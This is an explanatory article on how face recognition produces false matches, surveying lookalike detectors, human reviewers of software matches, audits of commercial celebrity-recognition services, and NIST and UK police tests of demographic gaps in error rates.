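ArcFace, the open-source model, turns each face into a vector of 512 numbers. The detector subtracts one vector from the other and keeps all 512 differences instead of reducing them to one similarity score. A classifier called a support vector machine then uses these differences to produce a number between 0 and 1, where values near 0 suggest the same person and values near 1 suggest lookalikes.

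The classifier needs many examples of lookalikes, and no public collection of good photos was large enough, so Rathgeb and colleagues made artificial lookalikes by morphing. They took photos of two people of the same sex, moved the first person's features halfway towards the second's, and blended their skin textures equally. They kept the first person's hair and outer face. The result looks like a close double of the first person, and the morph and the first person's photo serve as a lookalike pair. The researchers trained the classifier on 786 such pairs and 786 pairs of unaltered photos, with both photos in each unaltered pair showing the same person. They kept morphs out of the tests so that the classifier could not succeed by spotting traces of editing.

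On the HDA pairs, the detector had an equal error rate of 2.6% or 2.8%, depending on which morphing program was used to make the training pictures. At a setting that let 5% of lookalikes through, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine pairs. On the older Look-Alike Face database, its equal error rates were 2.7% and 3.0%, compared with 41% for the detector that Lamba and colleagues proposed in 2011.

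Better face vectors account for most of the improvement. Rathgeb and colleagues got an equal error rate of 3.7% on the HDA pairs using only the distance between two ArcFace vectors, with no special training. The detector removed between a quarter and a third of the remaining error. The comparison may also have been somewhat easy, because the lookalike photos came from the web and the same-person photos came from a separate research database. Differences between the two sources could have helped to separate lookalike pairs from same-person pairs.

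The detector might remove most of the wrong names from a celebrity search. In the earlier archive of 100,000 photos, software with a false match rate of one in 100,000 gave 970 right names and about 9,420 wrong ones. If the detector checked every name, rejecting 2.7% of the right ones and accepting 2.7% of the wrong ones, it would leave about 944 right names and 254 wrong ones. The share of right names would rise from 9% to 79%.

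That is too optimistic, because the 2.7% covers all lookalike pairs, including the easy ones. A detector that runs after a search receives only the pairs that the search has already accepted. In the HDA test, 17.2% of lookalike pairs passed the commercial system's strictest threshold. If all the detector's mistakes fell among those pairs, it would miss about 16% of the false matches. The archive would then keep about 1,480 wrong names, and only 39% of its names would be right. At a stricter threshold, the remaining pairs would be even harder to tell apart.

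A useful detector for a celebrity list would therefore have to learn from the false matches that the search produces. It would also need same-person examples that vary as much as pictures of celebrities do, with stage make-up, odd angles and decades between photos, or it would reject real stars. Finally, it would need reference photos for every name. A dedicated service that searches a gallery has these, but a vision-language model has no picture of the actor to compare with the holiday photo unless somebody supplies one.

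A vision-language model might serve as the second opinion. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) gave the model Grok-4 pairs of photos that a specialised system, AdaFace, had wrongly matched. Grok-4 classified the photos as showing different people and listed measurements such as eye width. One reply began with the statement that analysis "confirms this is a false positive match", so the prompt may have already revealed the answer. A fair test would mix false matches with true ones without telling the model which were which.

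### How well people tell faces apart

Rathgeb and colleagues suggest that a human examiner could review the cases their detector flags, since a person can consider ears and skin marks that the software doesn't use. How much this helps depends on how well people compare strangers' faces.

Lamba and colleagues showed celebrities and their doubles to 50 volunteers aged 10 to 57, who had ten seconds to rate each pair. The volunteers did about as badly as the algorithms, close to chance. Those who said they knew the faces did no better than those who did not. This result is surprising and may not be reliable, since the published version of the study reported higher accuracy for familiar faces, according to Rathgeb and colleagues.

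People have told twins apart more accurately when they had time. In an experiment by Biswas, Bowyer and Flynn (2011), 25 people looked at 100 pairs of photos for as long as they liked and judged whether each pair showed one person or two twins. Zang and colleagues report that the participants averaged 93% accuracy, with individual scores from 78% to 100%. The participants cited moles, scars or freckles for more than 40% of the pairs they got right, but for only 15% of those they got wrong. They were more accurate than the automatic matchers of the time. In a later experiment with 87 students, which included photos taken from different angles, a neural network did better than nearly all the students.

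People also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which may look alike to them. Psychologists call this the other-race effect. One explanation is that most people see more faces of their own group and learn which differences matter. Another is that people looking at somebody of another race notice the race first and pay less attention to what distinguishes the individual. If either is right, a picture editor may be worse at catching wrong names among faces from an unfamiliar group. Lamba and colleagues found no other-race effect in their experiment, though it was small.

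In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues tested 545 people in the United States on photos of celebrities. They first had to clean up two popular datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA. CelebA had merged Jennifer Lopez with another Jennifer and listed Neela Rasgotra, a fictional character, as a celebrity. Some people, such as the footballer Mesut Özil, appeared under two spellings of their names, and almost all of them had non-Western names. Mistakes like these can create a false demographic gap, because a system that correctly recognises a person under both spellings is marked wrong.

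The cleaned set had 7,447 photos of 2,545 celebrities. In one task, participants chose which of nine photos showed the same person as a reference photo. In the other, they decided whether two photos showed the same person. The wrong options always had the same sex and skin type as the right one, though Dooley and colleagues did not choose them as lookalikes. The researchers gave the same questions to six neural networks they had trained.

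| Celebrity in the photo | People, one of nine | Networks, one of nine | People, two photos | Networks, two photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned woman | 55.5% | 89.9% | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Darker-skinned man | 73.1% | 94.1% | 80.1% | 94.7% |
| Lighter-skinned woman | 67.2% | 91.3% | 78.7% | 94.9% |
| Lighter-skinned man | 78.3% | 94.7% | 83.1% | 94.9% |

The networks made far fewer errors than people, but both erred more often on the same groups. In the nine-photo task, both were wrong about twice as often with darker-skinned women as with lighter-skinned men. Dooley and colleagues found that the gaps were statistically similar in size for people and networks. A human checker would thus catch some of the software's errors but could not be expected to make the error rates equal across groups.

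Participants were more accurate when the celebrity had their own skin type, by 4.5% in the nine-photo task and 1% in the two-photo task. This advantage is small next to the gap of almost 23 percentage points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. Participants in every group also did better with men than with women, which an own-group advantage cannot explain. Part of the gap may come from the photos. For instance, women's hair and make-up might change more from one picture to the next.

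Dooley and colleagues also tested three commercial services. Amazon's service and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, were more than 97% accurate and made too few errors for any gap to be measurable. A gap could still exist, but finding it would take many more questions or harder ones. Microsoft's service was 93% accurate with two photos and 83% with nine, and it did better with men.

### People checking the software's matches

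In these experiments, people judged pairs that researchers had assembled. A checker in an archive instead reviews pairs that the software has already accepted, so any wrong pairs are by definition faces that a good matcher cannot tell apart.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, reproduced this situation with 801 untrained volunteers. They ran passport-style photos of about 2,090 people through four commercial algorithms and collected the false matches at different thresholds, excluding twins. Each volunteer judged nine false matches from one algorithm and three true matches. The volunteers were not told that software had accepted every pair.

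The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that pass only at lenient thresholds, where the false match rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They accepted 21% of those that still pass at strict thresholds, where the rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A stricter threshold therefore leaves fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder for people to catch. It is still worth using, because the software's false matches become a hundred times rarer between the two ranges, while people's acceptance of them rises only about two and a half times. The number that get past both the software and people falls roughly fortyfold.

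The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but at the strict thresholds volunteers accepted almost twice as many of the false matches from one algorithm as from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely on much the same features as people do, so a person reviewing their matches would catch fewer of the errors. A buyer who looks only at an algorithm's own error rates would not notice this difference.

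The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, counting answers of "not sure" as rejections. In the archive of 100,000 photos, these rates would leave about 650 of the 970 right names and 2,000 of the 9,420 wrong ones, or about three wrong names for every right one. The real result would probably be better, because Edakoth and colleagues used the hardest false matches in each range and the lowest-scoring true matches they could find. A picture editor may also know the actor's face well, unlike the volunteers. On the other hand, archive photos are often worse than passport pictures.

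Longer lists make the checker's task harder in another way. In their own experiment, Argueta and colleagues had 104 students study photos of a man until they could pick him out from others. After a short break, the students looked at six new photos, one at a time, and said whether any showed him. In some rounds, the researchers replaced his photo with the closest match ArcFace could find among photos of other men.

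When that match came from a list of 500 or 5,000 photos, students mistook him for the right man about 8% or 9% of the time, compared with 20% when it came from 24,000 photos. The students who picked anyone were also slightly more confident with the longest list than with the middle one (6.2 out of 10 against 5.4). The experiment used only eight target faces, all Black men in police photos, so the exact rates may not carry over to celebrities, though the increase with list length probably does. Hairstyles also misled the students, who often hesitated over photos of the right man because he had changed his hair.

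In the experiments so far, the checkers did not know what the software had concluded. In practice, the friend with the holiday photo sees the actor's name before looking closely at the face. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of face pairs, some with a label giving an earlier decision. The volunteers' judgements shifted towards the decision on the label, and it made no difference whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. The effect may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow an answer already on the screen more than a special trust in machines.

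Telling people to ignore the software's answer does not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants were told to disregard the labels from a fictitious algorithm, which was right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. They still did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that this influence is stronger when masks cover the lower half of the face. If other coverings have the same effect, people checking the software's matches will defer to it more when a celebrity is wearing sunglasses and a scarf.

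Deferring to good software is often sensible, because it is more accurate than most people. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who trusted the software more gained more from its help. But the average person with help still did worse than the software alone, which means people overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. Only a relatively skilled subgroup did better than the software alone.

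A checker who compares the two faces before seeing the software's answer could avoid being influenced by it. That takes longer, and broadcasters use the software to save time. The title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance* suggests that people rely more on the software's answer when they are in a hurry.

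## Audits of commercial services with celebrity photos

Auditors test a finished product from the outside. They upload photos as paying customers and compare the results with what they already know about the people pictured. Celebrities are convenient subjects because the web has many photos labeled with their names. But the most photographed people are also the most likely to appear in the software's training data, so audits of them measure some errors much better than others.

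### Naming the very famous

Raji and colleagues built the CelebSET test set for a study of the ethics of auditing commercial face recognition services. It contains photos of 80 much-photographed celebrities in four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019 they used the photos to test services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. No earlier audit had included Clarifai. They tested the services on naming the celebrities and on other tasks, including finding faces and estimating age, but only the naming results bear on celebrity recognition.

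All three services were least accurate with darker-skinned women.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming accuracy | 98.69% | 87.25% | 95.00% |
| Gap between best and worst group, in percentage points | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Implied error rate for darker-skinned women | 3.9–4.2% | 14.4–17.8% | 10.5–12.9% |
| Implied share of all errors that involved them | 74–81% | 28–35% | 53–64% |

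The first two rows are Raji and colleagues' results. The other two are calculated from those results, assuming each group supplied a quarter of the photos. They are ranges because the overall accuracy and the gap alone don't determine each group's exact results.

Which of the three services looks fairest depends on whether one compares groups by the difference between their error rates or by the ratio. Microsoft had the smallest gap in percentage points, but darker-skinned women accounted for about three quarters or more of its errors, and their error rate would have been at least 12 times that of the best group. Amazon had high error rates for every group, so its worst group's rate was less than twice its best group's. Microsoft still had the lowest error rate of the three for darker-skinned women.

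These results come from a small number of celebrities, only 20 per group if the four groups were equal. At that size, one woman whom a service never recognised would lower her group's accuracy by about five points, so Microsoft's whole gap could come from a single woman, and Clarifai's from two or three. The agreement between the services is some evidence of a real problem, but weaker evidence than three independent tests would provide, because all three services processed the same photos. CelebSET was also unbalanced by age, which may have affected the gaps.

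The accuracy figures also do not separate photos where the service gave no name from photos where it gave the wrong one. The difference would matter to a picture editor, because a photo with no name is only hard to find, while one with the wrong name is filed under another person.

### Who was on the lists

Raji and colleagues also examined which celebrities the services could identify. White people made up 74% of the names on Clarifai's public list and 37% of those in the dataset used as a proxy for Microsoft's list. Amazon kept its list secret, so the researchers could not analyze it.

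A stranger's risk of being misidentified as a celebrity depends on how many listed people come from the stranger's own group, so these percentages need converting into counts. Clarifai's list had 10,000 names in 2017, and Microsoft's had an estimated 100,000. If Clarifai's list was the same length in 2019, it had about 7,400 white people and 2,600 others. Microsoft's would have had 37,000 white people and 63,000 others, if all the remaining names belonged to people of other races.

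On Microsoft's list, a private person who is not white could therefore have matched about 24 times as many non-white celebrities as on Clarifai's, and a white person could have matched five times as many white celebrities.

Clarifai had a larger gap and a whiter list of celebrities, but the two services differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the list. Missing names are probably not the main reason for the larger gap, since the women in CelebSET were famous enough to be on most lists. A company that collects mostly white celebrities may also train its software mostly on white faces, which could make the software worse at recognising other people.

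### The people CelebSET left out

A service's celebrity database could include the 20 most photographed women in a group but hardly any of the group's other famous women. The service would then get an excellent CelebSET score but fail to name most of the others. To measure this gap, an auditor would need a broad list of famous people, compiled independently of the service, that includes regional television actors and minor-league athletes as well as film stars.

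CelebSET has no photos of private people either. A service that gave a famous name to every stranger could still score 100%.

Suchow and Gürkan (2023), in *Coincidental Generation*, tested celebrity recognition software on 1,000 portraits from an image generator. The people in the portraits do not exist, so any name is wrong. The software, for which they give Amazon Rekognition as the example, returned a celebrity's name for 144 of them. It returned a name only when its confidence was above 50%, so a stricter threshold would have removed some of these errors.

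Suchow and Gürkan then found a real photo of each celebrity whose name had come up and compared the two confidence scores. The real photo scored higher in 85% of the pairs, and the artificial face scored higher in the other 15%, which represented about 2% of the original 1,000 portraits. In those pairs, no threshold could reject the artificial face and accept the real photo. AWS advises customers that a 99% threshold can eliminate false alarms but may miss some potential matches, and in these cases the missed matches would include the real celebrity.

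Artificial faces may not be a fair sample of strangers. A generator might produce faces more regular than most people's, or might have learned from pictures of celebrities. Suchow and Gürkan also report no results by race or sex, so their experiment cannot show which private people are most at risk.

BuzzFeed News' *We Tested The FBI's Most Wanted List On Amazon's Celebrity Recognition Tool* describes a smaller test from 2018, in which reporters gave Amazon's tool 507 photos from the FBI's historical list of wanted criminals. The tool returned 17 celebrity matches with 95% to 100% confidence, a rate of 3.4%. It identified a suspected triple murderer as Bob Ross, the late television painting instructor, with 97% confidence. The reporters also tried 3,248 arrest photos from a NIST database, and the tool identified a black man in one of them as Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state,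 with 96% confidence. They didn't report the total number of celebrity matches among the arrest photos, so that test doesn't provide an error rate.

The 3.4% figure is hard to compare with Suchow and Gürkan's 14%, because the lower figure counts only matches with at least 95% confidence. Amazon dismissed the BuzzFeed test as "silly" and said that customers of the celebrity tool wanted results even if more of them were false. AWS's *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* describes the tool as allowing more false positives by design, so that it can recognise actors in costume.

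*Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV* (2020) used Amazon's tool to identify people in ten years of news broadcasts. The tool returned 162,307 different names, so its list had at least that many. AWS describes the list as "well over a hundred thousand", while Suchow and Gürkan put it at about eight million. Most of the names with less than ten hours of screen time belonged to "doppelgangers" of the people who were really on screen.

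If a minor actor never appears on a news channel, every match to that actor is wrong. An archivist could therefore trust Amazon's tool when searching for a leading politician but find mostly lookalikes when searching for a little-known name. The researchers checked by hand that the people they wrote about were not lookalikes. They also trained their own models for important people whom the tool missed or labelled inaccurately.

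### What became of the three products

CelebSET's percentages describe software as of October 2019, and at least two of the products have changed since. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) announced that customers would need approval to use celebrity recognition from 21 June 2022. Microsoft's *Image analysis transparency note* now describes a database of around a million faces, drawn from sources such as IMDb, Wikipedia and top LinkedIn influencers. That is ten times as many as Raji and colleagues estimated. Microsoft warns that the service might still fail to recognise some regional celebrities.

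According to the same note, the software compares each detected face with stored celebrity templates, so the longer list raises the risk of wrong names unless Microsoft has also improved the matching or tightened the threshold. Microsoft will retire the whole image analysis service on 25 September 2028. Its suggested replacements include GPT models.

Amazon still offers celebrity recognition, and AWS tells customers not to use it in ways that could harm civil liberties. It is unclear whether Clarifai still offers its celebrity model.

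### A faster audit of five services

Repeating an audit is slow when someone has to label thousands of photos. Knott, Serna and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology replaced most of this labeling with a calculation in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025). They tested the cloud services Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram on two sets of people.

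The first set had 80 celebrities, mostly singers and actors, with ten men and ten women in each of four groups: Asian, Black, younger white and older white. The second set had 2,755 athletes from the Tokyo Olympics, grouped by sex and by their country's region: Africa, East Asia or Europe. The researchers used country as a proxy for race, choosing countries with historically little mixing between populations. The African group also included Caribbean countries such as Jamaica and Haiti.

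For each name, the researchers searched the web for pictures from the previous 12 months, which the services were less likely to have trained on. They kept only pictures with exactly one face. The search name is still not a reliable label, because a search for Barack Obama also returns pictures of Michelle Obama and Joe Biden.

To work out which photos showed the same person, Knott and colleagues had each service score every pair of faces found under the same name. They rescaled the scores so that 1 was typical of two photos of the same person and 0 of two different people. Suppose seven of the ten photos found for a singer show her, and the other three show three different people. In a ten-by-ten table of the scores with her photos listed first, the scores for her photos form a seven-by-seven block of values near 1. The rest of the table is near 0, except along the diagonal, where each photo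 is compared with itself.

A standard piece of algebra can find such a block even when the photos are out of order. If C is the table, it looks for lists of numbers z, called eigenvectors, that satisfy

C z = λ z

In the example, one solution has a 1 for each of the singer's seven photos and a 0 for each of the other three. Its eigenvalue, λ, is 7, the size of the block. The computer can therefore find the largest group of matching photos without being told what the singer looks like, and the method assumes that this group shows her.

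Knott and colleagues kept a name only if exactly one λ was above 4, which means the name had at least four or five photos of one person. They discarded names with several large groups or none. For the remaining names, they in effect treated the five services' results as votes on whether each photo showed the right person.

To check the method, one of the researchers labelled the photos by hand, which took about 200 hours. The calculated labels matched the manual ones for about 99.5% of the celebrity faces and 97.8% of the athlete faces. These percentages cover only the faces the method kept, and it discarded about 70% of the athlete faces. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that discarding difficult cases makes the services look slightly more accurate than they are. Discarding them could also hide a demographic gap, since photos of the same person may never form a clear group if the services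 fail to match them. In this test, though, the manual labels led to the same conclusions about accuracy and bias as the calculated ones.

Luxand and Face++ were markedly less accurate than the other three services. All five did better with celebrities, who often pose in good light, than with athletes, who often grimace or wear goggles in photos. The clearest demographic gap was among the celebrities, where Amazon Rekognition and Verigram, two of the more accurate services, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women than for the other groups.

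Knott and colleagues warn that the photos, rather than the algorithms, may have caused the differences in error rates between groups. The groups with higher error rates were not the same for celebrities and athletes, and they consider it prudent to assume that much of the bias came from the test data. They used news articles to collect celebrity photos and found few articles about people of Asian origin. Each group had ten people, so two or three women whose appearance varied greatly between photos could also raise the error rate considerably. The person who labelled the photos lives in Europe and may have made more mistakes with Asian faces, though two people later reviewed every label that disagreed with the calculated one.

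The researchers compared groups by equal error rate, which is calculated at a separate threshold for each group, so the comparison may understate the gaps a customer would see. It also does not show whether Asian women would be affected more by false matches or by missed matches at the threshold a customer chose.

Knott and colleagues' results are also limited as evidence about celebrity recognition, because the services compared faces and did not have to choose a name from a list. Amazon says its celebrity tool uses completely different technology from its face matching, so the tool may not share the gap. Amazon's accuracy has differed between the two tasks. Its comparison service was more than 97% accurate on celebrities in Dooley and colleagues' experiment, while its naming tool was 87.25% accurate on CelebSET, although the photos were different too.

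Fast audits are useful mainly because researchers can repeat them. Knott and colleagues collected new celebrity photos in 2024 and found that Amazon's service had become more accurate since 2022, while those of Face++, Luxand and Tencent had changed little. The new photos might have been easier, so the researchers also ran the 2024 version of Amazon's service on the 2022 photos. The improvement remained, and they concluded that Amazon had probably changed its model. NIST runs much larger tests, but on software that companies submit, so it would not directly detect such a change in a cloud service.

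### Politicians and athletes matched to arrest photos

Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, searched 25,000 public arrest photos for every member of Congress. The ACLU used Amazon's general face search, which is separate from the company's celebrity tool, on its default settings. The test cost $12.33.

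The software falsely matched 28 of the 535 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, to people in the arrest photos. Like the woman in the holiday photo, the members were not on the list, so the software should have returned no match. On the same day, Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, another of the 28, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to demand a meeting, according to the ACLU.

About 5.2% of the members got a false match. If the software compared each face separately with all 25,000 photos, its false match rate was about two in a million per comparison. At that rate, a search of 100,000 celebrities would give about 19% of strangers a wrong name.

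*Facial recognition technology falsely identifies famous athletes*, from the ACLU of Massachusetts, describes a 2019 search for 188 professional athletes from four New England teams in a list of 20,000 arrest photos. The software falsely matched 27 of them, including the American football player Duron Harmon. That is about one in seven (the organisation says nearly one in six), and almost three times the rate for members of Congress, even though the list of photos was shorter. One likely reason is that the athletes were all men and mostly young, and many of the people in the arrest photos probably were too.

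In the Congress test, people of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, according to Snow. The software therefore falsely matched roughly 10% of members of colour and 4% of white members. Picking 28 members at random would produce a difference this large only once or twice in 100 tests.

Part of this gap may come from the racial make-up of the arrest photos rather than from the algorithm. Snow does not report that make-up, so the test cannot separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, members of colour were more likely to get a false match in this search.

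Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of the default 80% threshold, which an Amazon spokesperson called suitable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals, or other social media use cases". Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that the spokesperson recommended at least 95% for law enforcement. Soon afterwards, the Amazon executive Matt Wood recommended 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) and added that police should treat a match as only one piece of evidence. Holmes reports in *Patriots player Duron Harmon is speaking out* that the test on athletes also used 80%, a year after Amazon's objection.

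Amazon repeated the Congress test with a threshold of 99% and a list of 850,000 faces, and got no false matches, according to Wood, as quoted by the CCTV User Group. This is good evidence that the threshold caused most of the errors, since the list was more than 30 times longer than in the original test. But with only 535 people in the test, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 0.6%. The test also doesn't measure how many listed people the software would miss at 99%, because it searched for people who were not on the list. Customers who never change the setting get the 80% threshold, which Amazon considers wrong for police work.

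The technology website Comparitech later ran a similar test with 1,959 members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, using four sets of 25,000 arrest photos. At a threshold of 90%, the software misidentified 12 politicians. Six of them were not white, compared with only about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of Parliament. There were no false matches in this sample at 95%, but the 90% result suggests that a threshold can eliminate most false matches and leave the remaining ones unevenly distributed by race.

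Amazon's advice on thresholds is less reassuring for its celebrity tool. BuzzFeed News counted 17 false matches among the FBI photos, all with confidence scores of at least 95%. In Comparitech's test, the face search made no errors at a 95% threshold.

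## Large-scale tests across demographic groups, and the causes in dispute

Government laboratories can test on many more faces than the small celebrity audits did. Their photos come from visa offices and police stations rather than celebrity events, but testers can use them to measure false matches and misses separately for each demographic group.

### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people through 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. The photos came from US arrests, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the arrest photos had race labels. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

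False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

In the application photos, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In the arrest photos, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also elevated for African American and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men in every dataset, though this gap was smaller than the one between races. Children and the elderly had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

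Misses followed a different pattern from false matches. In the arrest photos, the algorithms missed Asian and American Indian people more often than white and African American people. In the border photos, they missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often, especially older people. African Americans in the arrest photos had a high false match rate but a low miss rate.

However, a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. The algorithms tested were prototypes that companies had submitted, not necessarily products on sale.

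### NIST's latest results

Developers have since replaced most of those algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated on 22 December 2025, describes the current search test. The list being searched contains border-crossing photos of about 350,000 adults. The probe photos, which are searched against that list, are good, visa-like portraits of about 654,000 people, some of whom are on the list. NIST divides everyone into eight groups by sex and region (Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia).

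The main measure is the false alarm rate, the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a match. It is equivalent to a wrong-name rate for a list of ordinary people. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the rate for East European women is one in 500, then applies that threshold to every group. The examples it highlights include a rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women, which means a false alarm in roughly 40% of searches, and a rate 19 times as high for West African women. But NIST also points to an algorithm whose rates are never more than three times its rate for East European women.

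These ratios partly reflect who is on the list. The list includes about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and fewer than 11,000 West African women. Dividing each false alarm rate by the number of listed people from the same group reduces the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. NIST makes the same kind of adjustment, and estimates that West African women have four times the false match rate of East European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

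Age widens the range further. NIST cites a one-to-one algorithm that, at a single threshold, falsely matches about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

According to NIST, leading algorithms are very accurate, but their errors generally fall unevenly across demographic groups, and gaps in false matches are still much larger than gaps in misses. It also says some developers have addressed the problem since 2019. A buyer who knows only that an algorithm is recent and accurate therefore can't tell whether its gap is threefold or two-hundredfold.

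### The UK police test

British police use software from Cognitec to search the Police National Database for people in crime-scene photos and videos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras. The laboratory searched for them in about 180,000 custody photos, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. Because the photos were balanced across these groups, their demographic mix cannot explain the gaps in accuracy.

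With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people on the list. But without a threshold, every search for an unlisted person returns a false match, so the laboratory tested several thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows false alarms at 0.8, where the gaps were large enough to assess, and misses at 0.8 and 0.9. A miss means the right person was not among the top two matches above the threshold.

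| Group | False alarms at 0.8 | Misses at 0.8 | Misses at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, black women had about 25 times as many false alarms as black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false alarms for all groups, but the software then missed 13% of black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. The police database has more than 19 million photos, about 100 times as many as the test list, so false alarms might still occur at 0.9 in real use.

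The figure for black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 5% or 15%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the rate for white women.

The National Physical Laboratory argues that a false alarm in a police search puts the person in the database at risk, because they may become a suspect, but does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe photo. An error in celebrity recognition gives the private person in the probe photo the wrong name, though the celebrity may not welcome the association either.

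The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) made the test public on 4 December 2025. Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. Under existing rules cited in that answer, a trained user and an investigating officer must check every potential match. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

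The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the problem only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Police run an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

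Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An archive that wants as many names as possible has a similar reason to prefer looser matching settings.

### What causes the gaps

A popular explanation is that developers train their software on too few faces from some groups. Celebrity photos are a convenient source of training data. If few of the celebrities are East Asian, a network trained on their photos may give different East Asian people similar vectors. Clarifai's celebrity list is mostly white, for example, although the company may have trained its software on other photos too.

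The best evidence for this explanation in NIST's tests comes from Chinese algorithms. All the algorithms were tested on the same East Asian faces, but some Chinese ones reversed the usual pattern and had low false match rates for them, and their developers probably had many East Asian photos. The comparison was not controlled, because the algorithms also differed in other ways and NIST did not know what was in their training data.

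A shortage of photos from one race also can't explain why women have more false matches than men across algorithms and datasets, or why the British software had so many more false alarms for black women than for black men. Training data could still explain these gaps if it included few women, or few black women in particular.

NIST cannot measure how much of the gap would remain after balanced training, because developers submit finished algorithms. To find out, researchers would need to train the same network on a skewed set and on a balanced one, then compare the groups at a single threshold. They would also have to decide whether to balance the number of people in each group, the number of photos of each person, or both. NIST attributes false match gaps partly to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false match rates. A network trained only to minimise total errors could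 still make more of them in one group, even if every group had the same number of photos.

Poor photography is a better explanation for misses than for false matches. NIST notes that dark skin can come out underexposed and fair skin overexposed, and that a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. The 2019 results fit this account. Miss rates were low for African Americans in arrest photos, which police take with standardised equipment, and high for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in hurried border photos. But these were different populations, so lighting may not be the only reason for the difference. Exposure might also have contributed to the British software's misses among black people, since most of the volunteers' photos had uncontrolled lighting.

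Gaps in false matches, however, appear even with good portraits. Critics have faulted NIST for using better photos than those in real use. NIST replies that algorithms can produce large gaps in false matches without poor photos, and that poor quality may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm. In separate experiments, researchers found that blurred or low-resolution probe photos increased false alarms, and that with such photos the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African American and white people.

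Changes in hairstyle or make-up between photos could cause misses, and shared styles could cause false matches. Öztürk and colleagues cite earlier research on hairstyle as a contributor to demographic gaps. But the British test is evidence against the idea that changes in appearance make women harder to recognise. At the 0.9 threshold, the software missed 7.1% of women and 9.2% of men, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such changes therefore don't explain women's higher false match rates, and shared hairstyles explain at most part of them.

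Faces in some groups may also really be more alike, which is plausible for children. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, quotes Apple's warning that its phone unlocking is less reliable for children under 13, whose distinctive features may not have fully developed. A group with many relatives on the list would also get more false matches.

Real similarity is a much weaker explanation for racial gaps. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should also have made more errors on them. Similarity depends on which features the software measures, and a network trained mostly on European faces may measure features that vary little among East Asians. NIST says that false matches arise primarily from anatomical similarity, but also that under-representation in training data can shift a group's scores. Both statements can be true if training determines which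 anatomical similarities the software measures.

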